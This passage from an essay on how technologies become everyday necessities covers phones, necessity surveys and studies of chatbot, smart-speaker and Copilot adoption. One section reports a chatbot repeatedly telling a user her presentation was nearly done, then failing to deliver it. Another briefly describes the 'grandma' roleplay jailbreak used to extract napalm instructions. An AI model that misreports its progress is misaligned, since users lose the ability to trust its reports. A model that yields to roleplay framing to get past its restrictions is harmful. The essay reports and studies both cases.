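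That last condition, reciprocal expectation, means that other people and institutions assume you have and use a technology. His chapter on it is titled "It is not your desire that decides". For example, an employee may dislike living by the clock, but colleagues who have agreed to meet at nine still expect the employee to be there.

Ling's three cases all became embedded, so comparing them can't show which conditions a technology needs to become embedded or in what order they must occur. The American farm telephone is a useful comparison because it partly failed to become embedded. Many families gave up their telephones when most farms didn't have one, which fits Ling's account but doesn't prove it, since the families had other reasons for giving them up too.

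### Arranging to meet

Before mobile phones, three friends who wanted to go out on Saturday would ring each other at home during the week and agree on a place and a time, such as seven o'clock outside the station. Once they had left home, they couldn't easily change the plan. If one missed a bus, the other two had to guess how long to wait, or find a phone box and hope that somebody at the late friend's home knew something. People therefore planned carefully and felt obliged to be punctual.

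With mobile phones, the three can agree to meet "in town, about seven" and settle the rest on the way. The one who misses the bus messages the others, who go to a café and reply with its name. None of them wastes any time or has to plan very carefully.

Suppose that one of the three has no mobile phone. She arrives at the station at seven, as she would have done in 1990, and finds nobody there. She can still read a timetable and keep an appointment, but keeping one only helps if her friends keep it too. They can go back to fixing everything in advance for her sake, send someone to fetch her, or stop inviting her. Her decision not to own a phone now causes extra work for them, and they may well tell her so.

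This case meets all four of Ling's conditions. If only one of the friends had a phone, they would still have to plan ahead. They also have to accept changing a plan at the last minute, which people once considered rude. Phone boxes become scarcer as callers stop using them, so the older method gets harder even for those who prefer it. And the friends expect each other to answer. Ling starts with the annoyance people feel when friends and family don't pick up, which would make little sense if carrying a phone were still a private choice.

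People can also come to expect others to have a more capable phone. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) describes Trevor, an 85-year-old who uses a location-sharing app when he meets his grandchildren in town, so that they can find each other. For families who do this, a phone that only makes calls is no longer quite enough.

### From friends to banks and car parks

A friend can make an exception for someone without a phone, but a driver at a car park that takes payment only through an app may have nobody to ask for one. Institutions usually also have a financial reason to stop offering alternatives. Age UK, a British charity for older people, describes "something of a 'Gold Rush'" in which organisations restrict or close their offline services to cut costs.

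Age UK cites a count by the consumer group Which? showing that 6,871 bank and building society branches, 69% of those open in January 2015, have since closed. In England, 72% of people aged 65 to 74 bank online, but only 31% of those aged 85 and over do. Public services have also moved online. One 79-year-old man told the charity that his doctor's surgery said it was no longer allowed to make appointments by telephone. When another person rang about a Blue Badge, the parking permit for disabled people, they were told to "go on the website".

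These services mostly require an internet connection, and a laptop would often do. Parking and tickets are the clearer cases of services that require a smartphone. Reeves (2026), in *Elderly drivers 'disadvantaged' by new nationwide parking rules as millions face difficulties*, reports an estimate that up to 2.9 million older British drivers lack access to parking apps. An American opinion article, *Participation in society shouldn’t require a smartphone* (2026), lists parking meters that accept payment only through an app, concerts that require an electronic ticket and discounts available only by scanning a code. It puts the number of Americans without a smartphone at 9%, or about 30 million people. (That number seems to include children.)

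People without the right device or skills cope in several ways, most of which have drawbacks. Andrew, who is 82 and does his banking and shopping online, says he would look elsewhere if a car park required an app. Cynthia, who is 90 and has never been online, has her nephew do her online banking. Like the German women whose husbands handled the internet, she depends on someone else for access and would lose it if he moved away. Elizabeth, a 64-year-old with a degree in clinical sciences, has taken a break from some of her volunteering because she couldn't keep up with the technology and the organisers had no time to show her.

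Owning a smartphone is not always enough to meet other people's expectations. Jones (2025), in *Tyranny of the apps*, interviewed a man in his late fifties who would count as connected in a survey of ownership because he has a second-hand iPhone. He refuses to download apps, partly for security reasons, and feels penalised for it. In a British survey of more than 2,000 people reported by Public Sector Executive, nearly one in five said they couldn't use government digital services without support.

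Age UK's larger figures come from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which interviewed people in 2023 and 2024. About 13% of people over 65 in England, or 1.4 million, never go online. Another 25% go online but do relatively little there, and two-thirds of this group get help some or all of the time. For some households, the phone is the only internet connection. *Digital Access Affordability* (Yates, 2026) finds that 3% of UK households are offline and a further 7% have only mobile data.

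Age UK campaigns on this issue and chose its stories to support its case. It acknowledges that many services still have an offline route, though organisations are gradually withdrawing these and sometimes advertise them only online. Some of its interviewees manage quite well without the internet. Vincent, who is 92, gets paper bank statements and walks into his surgery, where the staff know him. Age UK doesn't say what share of essential services have no offline route left, which would be the best measure of how far the change has gone.

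People who stay with an older technology can't be sure it will remain available, either. British telephone companies plan to finish replacing the copper landline network with internet-based phone services by the end of January 2027. In July 2025 the regulator Ofcom estimated that 3.2 million landline customers had yet to switch. Some of them have a personal alarm that calls for help through the landline. Age UK links the deaths of two alarm users in 2023 to the changeover.

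This dependence is not inevitable everywhere. In Latin America and the Caribbean, people complete 48% of government transactions in person and only 14% entirely online, according to IDB's *When Government Goes Digital, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026). Offline transactions take about six hours on average, and online ones about 40 minutes. Citizens there still have an alternative, but its slowness gives them a strong reason to want the online version.

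### Luxury or necessity?

Since 1973, American pollsters have asked people whether various household goods are a necessity or "a luxury you could do without". The Roper organisation ran the early polls, and the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University repeated the question in 1996. The Pew Research Center took it up in 2006 and added the mobile phone. The figures below are the percentages of adults who called each item a necessity, taken from *Luxury or Necessity?* (Taylor, Funk and Clark, 2006) and *The Fading Glory of The Television and Telephone* (Taylor and Wang, 2010). A dash marks a year without a figure.

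| Item | 1973 | 1978 | 1983 | 1996 | 2006 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90 | 87 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| Clothes washer | 88 | 82 | 87 | 86 | 90 | – | – |
| Clothes dryer | 54 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 83 | 66 | 59 |
| Television set | 57 | 58 | 64 | 59 | 64 | 52 | 42 |
| Home air conditioning | 26 | 31 | 38 | 51 | 70 | 54 | 55 |
| Car air conditioning | 13 | 22 | 31 | 41 | 59 | – | – |
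| Dishwasher | 10 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Microwave | – | – | – | 32 | 68 | 47 | 45 |
| Home computer | – | – | 4 | 26 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Cable or satellite television | – | – | – | 17 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| Landline phone | – | – | – | – | – | 68 | 62 |
| Mobile phone | – | – | – | – | 49 | 49 | 47 |
| High-speed internet | – | – | – | – | 29 | 31 | 34 |
| Flat-screen television | – | – | – | – | 5 | 8 | 10 |
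| iPod | – | – | – | – | 3 | – | – |

In 2006, 74% of American adults had a mobile phone and 49% called it a necessity. In 2010, 82% used one, but the share calling it a necessity was 47%, no real change given a margin of error of about three points. This is more surprising because Pew interviewed people only on landlines in 2006, so it missed those who had given up their landline and presumably relied most on a mobile. Including mobile numbers in 2010 should have raised that share.

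Answers to the question seem to reflect the state of the economy as well as people's reliance on things. The share calling a microwave a necessity fell from 68% to 45% between 2006 and 2010, a period that included a deep recession, and it is unlikely that so many households had learned to cook without one. The share calling a television a necessity also fell, even though the average home had 2.86 sets in 2009, up from 2.43 in 2000. People who are short of money may think harder about what they could do without. By contrast, 90% called the washing machine a necessity in 2006, although only 82% of homes had one.

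Answers to a different Pew question did change. In 2006, 43% of mobile owners said it would be very hard to give up their phone, and 51% said so in a 2008 report. This question comes closer to measuring dependence, but it leaves out people who are under pressure to buy a phone and haven't.

The decline of the landline suggests that people expect each other to be reachable and care less about which device makes that possible. The share of American households with a landline fell from 97% in 2001 to 74% by 2010. Among adults under 30, 59% called the mobile phone a necessity and 46% said the same of the landline, while among those over 65 the figures were 29% and 77%. Pew Research Center's *Luxury or Necessity?* (2009) found that people who considered a mobile phone necessary were less likely than others to consider a landline necessary. They could give up the landline because callers could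 still reach them by mobile.

### What the British public agrees people need

Researchers at Loughborough University use a slower method for the Minimum Income Standard, which they have published since 2008 with the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), an anti-poverty charity. They ask groups of people, typically six to eight in the early research, to agree on what a household needs for an acceptable minimum standard of living. This standard includes food, clothes and shelter, as well as being able to take part in society. Participants consider the needs of an imaginary person, not their own, and picture walking around that person's home. They have to give reasons for including an item, and later groups check the list.

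*A Minimum Income Standard for the UK, 2008–2018* (Davis, Hirsch and colleagues, 2018) describes how phones and the internet entered the list. The 2008 groups included a cheap pay-as-you-go mobile for emergencies and occasional calls, after "much debate" about whether it was essential. By 2018 nobody in the groups disputed the need for a mobile phone. They discussed only how good it had to be, and settled on a low-cost smartphone. One woman in Peterborough said, "I would expect almost everybody to have a phone with the internet." She added that the shops no longer sold phones that only call and text. Her first remark is an example of reciprocal expectation, and her second describes one of the changes in supply that make it harder to resist.

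The internet took longer to be accepted as a necessity. In 2008 the groups thought that only families with school-age children needed a computer, for homework, and that only secondary school pupils needed to be online. Two years later, groups decided that all working-age households needed a computer and a home internet connection. JRF's *A minimum income standard for the UK in 2010* (2010) records that they gave job searches and discounts as reasons, and that pensioners agreed the internet was becoming more important but did not think they needed it at home. Pensioner groups changed their minds in 2014.

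Schoolchildren came first because their schools already expected something of them. An observer in 2008 could have treated this as an early sign and asked which other institutions were about to do the same. Davis and colleagues report that by 2010 groups were pointing to public services that directed people to websites. They also cite cuts to libraries and the decline of internet cafés as reasons people came to expect to go online at home.

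According to Davis and colleagues, the standard adds a new technology once that technology is widely used, moderately priced and important in everyday life. The standard is not designed to give an early warning, but it can add a technology before nearly everyone has it. Pensioner groups agreed in 2014 that every pensioner needed home internet, yet 47% of people aged 75 and over still had no internet at home in 2019, according to Ofcom figures in JRF's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). That share had fallen to 20% by 2025.

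The British research began too late to show when people came to see the mobile phone as a necessity, since the phone was on the first list. The American figures show that about half of adults considered it a necessity when roughly three-quarters had one, and that the share who thought so then stopped rising. Both series therefore recorded the need after the technology had become common but before everyone had it. By then, some of the institutions that created the need had reorganised.

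Neither series has yet included AI as a possible necessity. Pew appears to have last asked the luxury question in 2010. The British groups that met between October 2025 and February 2026 kept home broadband for every household and specified that each adult and secondary school child should have a smartphone that can run a wide range of apps. They added a streaming subscription for working-age adults without children, partly so people could join in conversations about popular programmes. JRF's account of the phones, broadband and home technology they chose does not mention AI assistants.

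AI has come up in a related project, though. Good Things Foundation's *A Minimum Digital Living Standard for UK Households in 2025* (2025) sets out what groups of the public agreed a household needs to feel digitally included, such as an entry-level smartphone for each adult. According to Loughborough University's *New national benchmark reveals what UK households need to be digitally included* (2025), every group mentioned that it was hard to keep up with digital change, particularly the recent expansion of AI. People can feel pressure to keep up with AI, as some students already do, well before they would say that everyone needs an AI assistant.

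## Chatbots in daily routines

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a phone or computer can start using a chatbot in a minute or two, often without paying. Unlike a freezer, it takes up no space in the home, so visitors can't see whether someone has one and a fieldworker can't mark it on a floor plan. Researchers have nevertheless started to study closely how people adopt chatbots, some using ideas from domestication research.

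### Learning by playing

Some of the first users learned what chatbots could do by playing with them in public. *'Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again'* (Heuser and Vulpius, 2026) is an online ethnography of early adopters on two Reddit forums, one about ChatGPT and one about the image generator Midjourney. It identifies three kinds of play: jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions), roleplaying and asking "what if". The title refers to a trick that combined the first two, in which users asked a chatbot to play a grandmother who told stories about making napalm.

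Domestication researchers would call this appropriation. It was also a kind of conversion, because forum members showed strangers what they had done with a chatbot while still learning to use it.

The forums are a poor guide to ordinary use, though. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a packing list, or tried it twice and lost interest, had little reason to post about it. The posts also can't show where a chatbot fitted into anyone's day.

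### A year of students' messages

Chat histories are better evidence of when people use chatbots during the day. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one university in the northeastern United States, a total of 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats. Two researchers developed a set of categories by reading 1,882 of the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model then sorted the whole collection. The model's labels agreed well with human judgments on samples of 100 messages per category.

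The students mostly used ChatGPT as what the researchers call a workhorse, asking for definitions, explanations, code and short pieces of writing. They usually stopped after one or two exchanges. The words "Group of answer choices" appear in 1,391 messages, evidently because students pasted in multiple-choice questions from their courses. Less often, they corrected ChatGPT's mistakes or treated it politely as a sort of companion. Ten students used it to test their own understanding, for example by proposing an interpretation of *Frankenstein* and asking whether it was right. Only seven openly questioned whether they could believe an answer.

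The chat histories are good evidence of incorporation because each message is timestamped, so the researchers didn't have to rely on memory or diaries. Students used ChatGPT less during spring break, the summer and the winter holidays, which suggests that they had fitted it into their coursework more than into the rest of their lives. But they also had no homework during those breaks, so the drop doesn't mean that they could easily manage without it. The histories also don't show what students would otherwise have done with the 13 minutes an average session lasted.

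*From Tutor to Confidant* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same students, matched their habits to all four processes. Its examples of objectification were students learning how to phrase requests and building up their own collections of prompts. This is a much looser use of the term than applying it to the place of a television in a living room. A chat history can't show whether a student kept ChatGPT open in a tab all day or had to go looking for it.

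The two accounts also differ on how much the students treated ChatGPT as a confidant. In the earlier one, emotional support was a significant use, and students expressed gratitude or celebrated a success in 12% of interactions. The later paper counts particular phrases and finds "thanks" or "thank you" only 31 times. It also finds only a handful of messages that expressed personal difficulty, nearly always because the student wanted help with a task, such as writing an email to a professor. Counting phrases misses some warmth, but it makes the later paper's more modest account easier to check.

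When ChatGPT made mistakes, some students argued with it. One, working through a chemical engineering problem, noticed that it had left out the density and gave it the right equation. Others left. A student looking for recent young-adult fiction got a full synopsis of a novel that did not exist. The student asked where to find it, asked one unrelated question and ended the session. Ammari and colleagues interpret these exits as a sign that the students were judging how far to trust ChatGPT. That is plausible, but a student may equally have believed the novel existed and gone to look for it in a library. Anyone who checked an answer in a textbook would have left no trace in the chat, so more than seven students may have been checking.

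### Company for the chores

Replika is a companion app rather than a general-purpose chatbot, and its users create a character to talk to. In *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) studied 20 women who used it. Depounti found them through online Replika communities and interviewed them in late 2023, mostly by video call. The women were 22 to 61 years old, 13 lived in the United States, and all opened the app at least once a day.

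Many of the women had extraordinary ideas about Replika. Some thought it might be conscious, and one spoke of a new species. They also made it part of their ordinary routines, and most talked to it in the morning and again in the evening. When Julie couldn't find paneer at the shop, she messaged her Replika, which suggested tofu, and she kept chatting with it as she shopped and cooked. Melissa told hers she was going to mop the floor, and it proposed a "mopping party" with upbeat music. Depounti and Natale argue that the women's extraordinary ideas helped them domesticate the app by making dull chores more interesting.

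Melanie began using Replika after foot surgery, when she was stuck at home and had run out of things to watch. She thought she might never have used it without the operation. Upheavals at home also changed the habits of the German couples Peil and Röser studied.

The company that makes Replika also encourages the routine. Users earn virtual coins and gems for logging in seven days in a row, and two long-term users prioritized collecting them. Another, Angela, kept breaking her streak even when she had talked to her Replika every day, because the app counts a visit only once the user leaves the chat and looks at the character's room. The company designed this room, which is about as close as a chatbot comes to having a place in the home. Log-in records from this app would therefore mix the women's own habits with habits the company rewards.

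In Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life*, Depounti says that the app often fills quiet moments in people's days and does not replace their relationships. The interviews support the first claim. It is harder to establish from users' own accounts whether they saw less of their friends, and the researchers did not interview the friends.

### The presentation that never came

Researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy Gemic used methods closer to those of the first British household studies. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 people aged 18 to 65 in New York, Berlin and Singapore, a total that seems to include some friends and relatives of the main participants. The main participants all used a chatbot every day, usually ChatGPT. Between April and June 2025, they made short videos about three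 experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Many went through their recent chatbot conversations with the interviewer. Four participants in each city also brought a friend or relative to a joint interview, which let the researchers compare accounts, and twelve gave a further interview online.

They most often described a stronger sense of agency, meaning the ability to shape the world around them. They felt better able to finish tasks, think clearly, handle their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions. One who did, a father in Singapore, had learned enough about autism to question the clinicians treating his son.

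An American business owner in her thirties, whom the researchers call Rhonda, used chatbots for work, health advice and her personal relationships. She had to present her small business to investors at short notice, so she asked a chatbot to build the presentation, and it agreed. She checked several times, and each time it told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to produce the presentation. She wrote to it, "I just cannot do this with you right now," and made the presentation herself.

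She kept using chatbots after the failure, which mattered less to her than what she felt she had gained over time. She told the researchers that AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult. She estimated that she had gone from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%, and felt that AI was bringing out the person she needed and wanted to be.

Rhonda could still make a presentation in a hurry, so she did not depend on the chatbot for that task. But for some time she had a false belief about what it was doing, which is a small example of situational disempowerment as Sharma and colleagues define it. A New Yorker who picked up the telephone after the 1975 fire knew at once that the line was dead, whereas Rhonda discovered the chatbot's failure very late because it kept answering her.

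Other participants were just as forgiving. Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long conversation that it had invented a figure. He laughed it off and said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Dagmar, a German lawyer, used chatbots for translation in her practice although she found their errors hard to spot.

Beacock and colleagues argue that the usual theory of trust in machines can't explain this. In that theory, people start relying on a machine once it has proved reliable, rely on it more as it performs well, and stop trusting it when it fails. The participants were instead weighing how capable AI made them feel against the possible consequences of an error.

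This may be less new than the researchers suggest, since people also put up with unreliable cars if they badly need to get to work. It is hard to tell how common such forgiveness is, because the researchers recruited daily chatbot users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad enough mistake. The students and the Replika users were likewise people who had kept using their chatbots. To find out how often errors drive people away, researchers would have to follow a group from their first use and record who stopped and what happened beforehand.

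Worry did not seem to change how people used chatbots much either. Many participants feared becoming dependent or losing mental sharpness. Travis, who was pleased with how AI helped him analyse data, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by the security software company F-Secure, suggests the same. About 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots, and 36% rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident.

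### Felt gains and real ones

Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory. People may have become more confident without gaining any skill or material benefit. They may also be getting more done now while losing abilities they will need later, through what the researchers call deskilling and the repeated delegation of judgment. Feeling more capable in their own lives rarely made participants feel they could influence society. Elsa, a German actor and writer, felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it."

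Some users' claims about how AI helped them are easier to believe than others. Liam, in New York, needed to fix a door and didn't know the name of a part, so he sent ChatGPT a photograph, and afterwards the door worked. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her faster promotion and higher pay because it had helped her write emails and prepare for meetings. She may be right, but people also get promoted without AI, and the researchers couldn't know what would have happened to her otherwise. Nobody could measure the 20 points of potential that Rhonda felt she had gained.

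Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 5,154 American adults said whether they understood the basics of AI and then judged 12 statements about it. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all respondents. Yet daily users judged only 49% of the statements correctly, one point above the average. The participants were not a random sample, and confident people may be keener to use AI. Still, the daily users' own reports made them seem much better informed than they were.

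The people who felt they had gained most tended to have unpredictable lives. Angela, an American participant in the Jigsaw research, was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She explained that her other support had been disappearing, so the chatbot had not necessarily pushed the friend out. Similarly, in Cowan's history, servants seem to have left households before washing machines arrived. Still, someone in Angela's position has few alternatives if the chatbot changes or becomes expensive. By contrast, Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used chatbots mainly for paperwork, lesson planning and looking things up, and did not feel that they had changed his prospects.

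The Jigsaw interviews also include a few signs of conversion. Charmaine's colleagues told her she spoke differently and thought more broadly. Dagmar worried people would think her lazy if they knew how much she used AI. Neither woman said other people expected her to use a chatbot. But if Charmaine's colleagues get used to more polished emails, they may expect the same of everyone, much as families came to expect cleaner sheets.

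The researchers acknowledge that their participants were keen early users who don't represent the wider public, and that Google, which sells its own chatbot, funded the research. They also note that they did the fieldwork before AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, became widespread.

### One household in six

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households were not recruited for an interest in AI. They had let a measurement company, Comscore, record the sites they visited in return for rewards such as free software. By the last quarter of 2023, 9.3% had visited ChatGPT at least once, and a year later 16.3% had.

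Over the same year, ChatGPT's share of browsing time grew from 0.14% to 0.40%, which is still only about half a minute in every two hours. Only one household in six had ever used it, so the share among those households was presumably about 2.5%. These figures leave out phones and work computers, so they understate how much people used AI.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025), an earlier version with a slightly different sample, reports that 14.0% of households had tried ChatGPT in December 2024 but only 6.3% used it regularly. Nearly 20% of households headed by someone aged 18 to 24 had tried ChatGPT, compared with 9% of those headed by someone aged 65 or over.

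The economists also wanted to know whether ChatGPT saved people time. A household might start using it because somebody was looking for a job, and the job search itself would change the household's browsing. So they looked at which sites each household had used in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites it could partly replace, such as Wikipedia and homework sites, were more likely to start using it later. If these households' browsing would otherwise have changed in the same way as that of similar households, any later difference between the two groups must be due to ChatGPT.

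On this basis, they estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of a household's browsing by about 30 percentage points, while time spent on useful tasks stayed the same. By their model, people became about twice as efficient at those tasks. Visits fell most for the kinds of site ChatGPT can replace, such as search and news. That could be an early sign of dependence if some of these sites lose enough visitors to close, as the commercial laundries did.

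This research has an advantage over the Australian appliance survey because it follows the same households from before they had the technology. But the estimated effect looks too large. It implies that leisure browsing rose to more than four times its previous level, a lot to attribute to a site that took up perhaps 2.5% of users' browsing. One possible explanation is the pandemic. In 2021 many American children were still doing some of their schoolwork at home, and their families would have spent less time on homework sites by 2024 with or without ChatGPT. The economists allowed for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, but these may not fully capture such a change.

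Schubert, one of the economists, gives a plainer account in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* and reports that the gaps between households show no sign of closing. Schubert reasons that AI is in the news so much that a lack of awareness can't be what stops people from trying it.

### People who cut down or stay away

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a representative survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Of those who had never used chatbots, 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing site, cites Pew figures showing that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily.

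A survey by the publisher Future seems to contradict this growth. *Has the AI novelty worn off?*, an article on Future's site TechRadar, reports that heavy daily use "plummeted 31%" in a year. This is a relative fall. In 2026, 14% of the 1,008 respondents used chatbots several times a day, which implies about 20% a year earlier. The share who never used them rose from about 24% to 30%.

If both surveys had used random samples of that size, a six-point fall would be too large to attribute to chance. But the article doesn't explain how Future chose its respondents, and they included readers of its own publications, who used AI about twice as much as everyone else. If those readers made up a smaller share of respondents in 2026, reported heavy use would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits. The mix of countries could also affect the result. In an earlier Future survey, reported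 in TechRadar's *A third of people say they’re now using generative AI daily*, 40% of British respondents used AI at least daily, compared with 34% of Americans. Pew's survey is much stronger evidence about how many people use chatbots, but it took place months before Future published its results, so it can't rule out a recent dip among heavy users.

Figures for daily use also depend on what the question covers. In May 2026, Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends* survey of 4,156 British people found that 10% used standalone AI apps every day, a quarter of the figure Future had earlier reported for Britain. Deloitte's question excluded AI built into search engines and other software, which many people use without seeking it out.

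There is better evidence that people deliberately limit how much AI they use. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% do so, mostly because of worries about privacy and security. The figure comes from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, which the polling company Deltapoll carried out for King's and the research programme Responsible AI UK (2026). King's presents it as a sign that AI is becoming less popular. Attitudes had become more negative over three years, but someone who limits their use may still use AI every day, and a single survey can't show whether more people are limiting it than before.

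None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they can't show how many gave chatbots up. They also didn't establish whether people who cut down found it difficult, which would tell us more about dependence. Someone who stops using a chatbot in 2026 can probably count on friends to manage, as the farm families who gave up their telephones could, but perhaps not on an employer.

In Future's survey, 26% of respondents gave fear of becoming too dependent as a reason for avoiding AI. People who avoid it for this reason are trying to do on their own what the Amish did as a community. They can keep to their decision as long as it affects nobody else, but they have no shared rule to cite if a school or employer starts to expect everyone to use AI.

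## Assistants that arrive without being chosen

The students, Replika users and Jigsaw participants had all decided to open a chatbot. Many people got their first voice assistant without choosing one, because somebody gave them a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with a microphone that answers spoken requests. Amazon introduced the Echo in 2014, and Google followed with Google Home in 2016. Both companies soon sold small versions cheap enough to be given as presents or free extras. In 2018, the music service Spotify offered a free Google Home Mini to American subscribers on its family plan.

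When a couple receive a smart speaker as a gift, they skip the part of appropriation in which they would discuss whether they want one and what they would do with it. Somebody still has to plug it in, connect it to the wireless network and find a shelf for it. A family with no use for it can leave it in its box, as many did with home computers in the 1980s.

### What people asked their speakers to do

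*Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants* (Bentley, Luvogt, Silverman and colleagues, 2018) analysed the voice histories of Google Home speakers in 88 homes. The histories covered an average of 110 days and contained 65,499 commands in total, or about seven a day per home. People gave certain kinds of command at certain times of day, so the speakers had become part of household routines. On some topics, commands grew longer as people tried new phrasings, but people rarely explored new topics.

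*Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), by Ammari, Bentley and others, added the logs of 82 Amazon devices and interviews with 19 users. The most common commands were to play music, search for information and control other household devices, such as lights. In 2021 Bloomberg reported on internal Amazon documents showing that people mostly used the speakers to play music, set timers and switch on lights. The documents also showed that, in some years, between 15% and 25% of new users had stopped using theirs by the second week.

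Few households would struggle to replace these habits. Someone whose speaker breaks can set the timer on the cooker and get up to turn off the lamp. The logs probably overstate ordinary use, since a family that had put its speaker in a drawer had little history to share. The logs also don't record which speakers were gifts, so they can't show whether people who were given one used it less than people who bought one.

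Averages can also hide a few people who rely heavily on a speaker. In interviews for *Externalized domestication* (Brause and Blank, 2020), a study based on domestication theory, users described using their speakers for company, to help them fall asleep, for health care and to make their homes more accessible. A count of commands would miss these uses. A person who can't easily reach a light switch may give only two commands a day and still find it very hard to do without the speaker.

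Most households that got a speaker, though, did not come to depend on it. It is uncertain how far this applies to newer assistants, because the speakers of 2018 couldn't do much. In 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant that uses the same kind of AI as chatbots and works on most of the Echo speakers already in people's homes. A family that was given a speaker and uses it as a kitchen timer can now end up with a chatbot without getting a new device.

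### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft could bring an AI assistant into millions of households without a new device, because they already paid for Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 the company added its assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices. The annual price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan.

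A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft led about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal to believe that they had to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. They could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot.

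The ACCC illustrates this with a subscriber who bought a Personal plan in April 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed the subscriber to say that AI features were coming and that the price would go up at the next renewal. A second email, about a week before renewal, gave the new price and explained how to cancel. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan. To find it, the subscriber would have had to open the subscriptions page of their Microsoft account, choose "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The subscriber did nothing, and Microsoft renewed the plan at 159 dollars on 19 April.

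The regulator learned of the hidden option largely from the public, including people who had found it while cancelling or discussed it on Reddit.

Microsoft apologised in November 2025, ten days after the case began, according to AAP's *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds*. It emailed subscribers a list of the plans and offered refunds to eligible people who switched to Classic. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer," the company wrote in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

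Microsoft is still contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out its defence. Microsoft accepts that its emails and blog post did not mention the Classic plan. But it argues that people who subscribe to software are paying for something that keeps changing, so Copilot was an ordinary update and not a separate product. It describes Classic as a "retention offer", a temporary plan for people who were already leaving, with no further AI updates. It also points to a support article and a blog post from January 2025 that did mention the plan.

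Maddocks thinks the company will struggle to win, because a court will ask what an ordinary reader would have understood from the emails. The court had not ruled when the firm published its analysis in July 2026.

Other regulators have since taken up the same events, including Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an investigation on 27 July 2026. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the regulator had made no finding at that stage and planned to give an update by the end of the year. *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026), by the British law firm Slaughter and May, explains how the change worked in Britain. Microsoft gave existing subscribers Copilot free until their renewal date, then moved them to a plan costing about £25 a year more unless they switched or cancelled. New customers could no longer buy the old plans.

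The Italian Competition Authority is also investigating Microsoft. Calatayud reports in *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles* that the authority is concerned Microsoft made the price rise hard to avoid by putting people on the more expensive plan by default.

The courts and regulators are considering what Microsoft told its customers, not whether anybody came to rely on Copilot. The number of subscriptions that include Copilot is almost useless for measuring reliance, because some of the 2.7 million Australians must have used it every day and others may never have noticed the button. The number of people who took the refund offer could have been informative, since they evidently valued Copilot at less than 50 dollars a year, but iTnews could not establish how many were eligible or would accept. Those who stayed on the more expensive plan would also include people who never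 read the email.

The case does show how dependence on an older product can bring a new one into the home. The head of the ACCC, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, called the Office programs "essential in many people's lives" and said there were few substitutes for the bundle. A family with ten years of Word documents and its photographs in Microsoft's online storage would hesitate to cancel over an assistant it didn't want, because paying the extra money would be easier than moving everything.

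The Classic plan may also be only a temporary way out, because Microsoft can withdraw it while people still want it, whereas commercial laundries closed after their customers had left. Subscribers have been able to switch Copilot off since January 2025, according to Maddocks, but those on the newer plan still have to pay for it.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to its messaging app, WhatsApp. When the Italian Competition Authority (2025) announced an investigation that July, it noted that users had not asked for the assistant and that Meta had placed it prominently and built it into the search bar. Someone looking for an old message would therefore come across it. Meta later added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" command, according to the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

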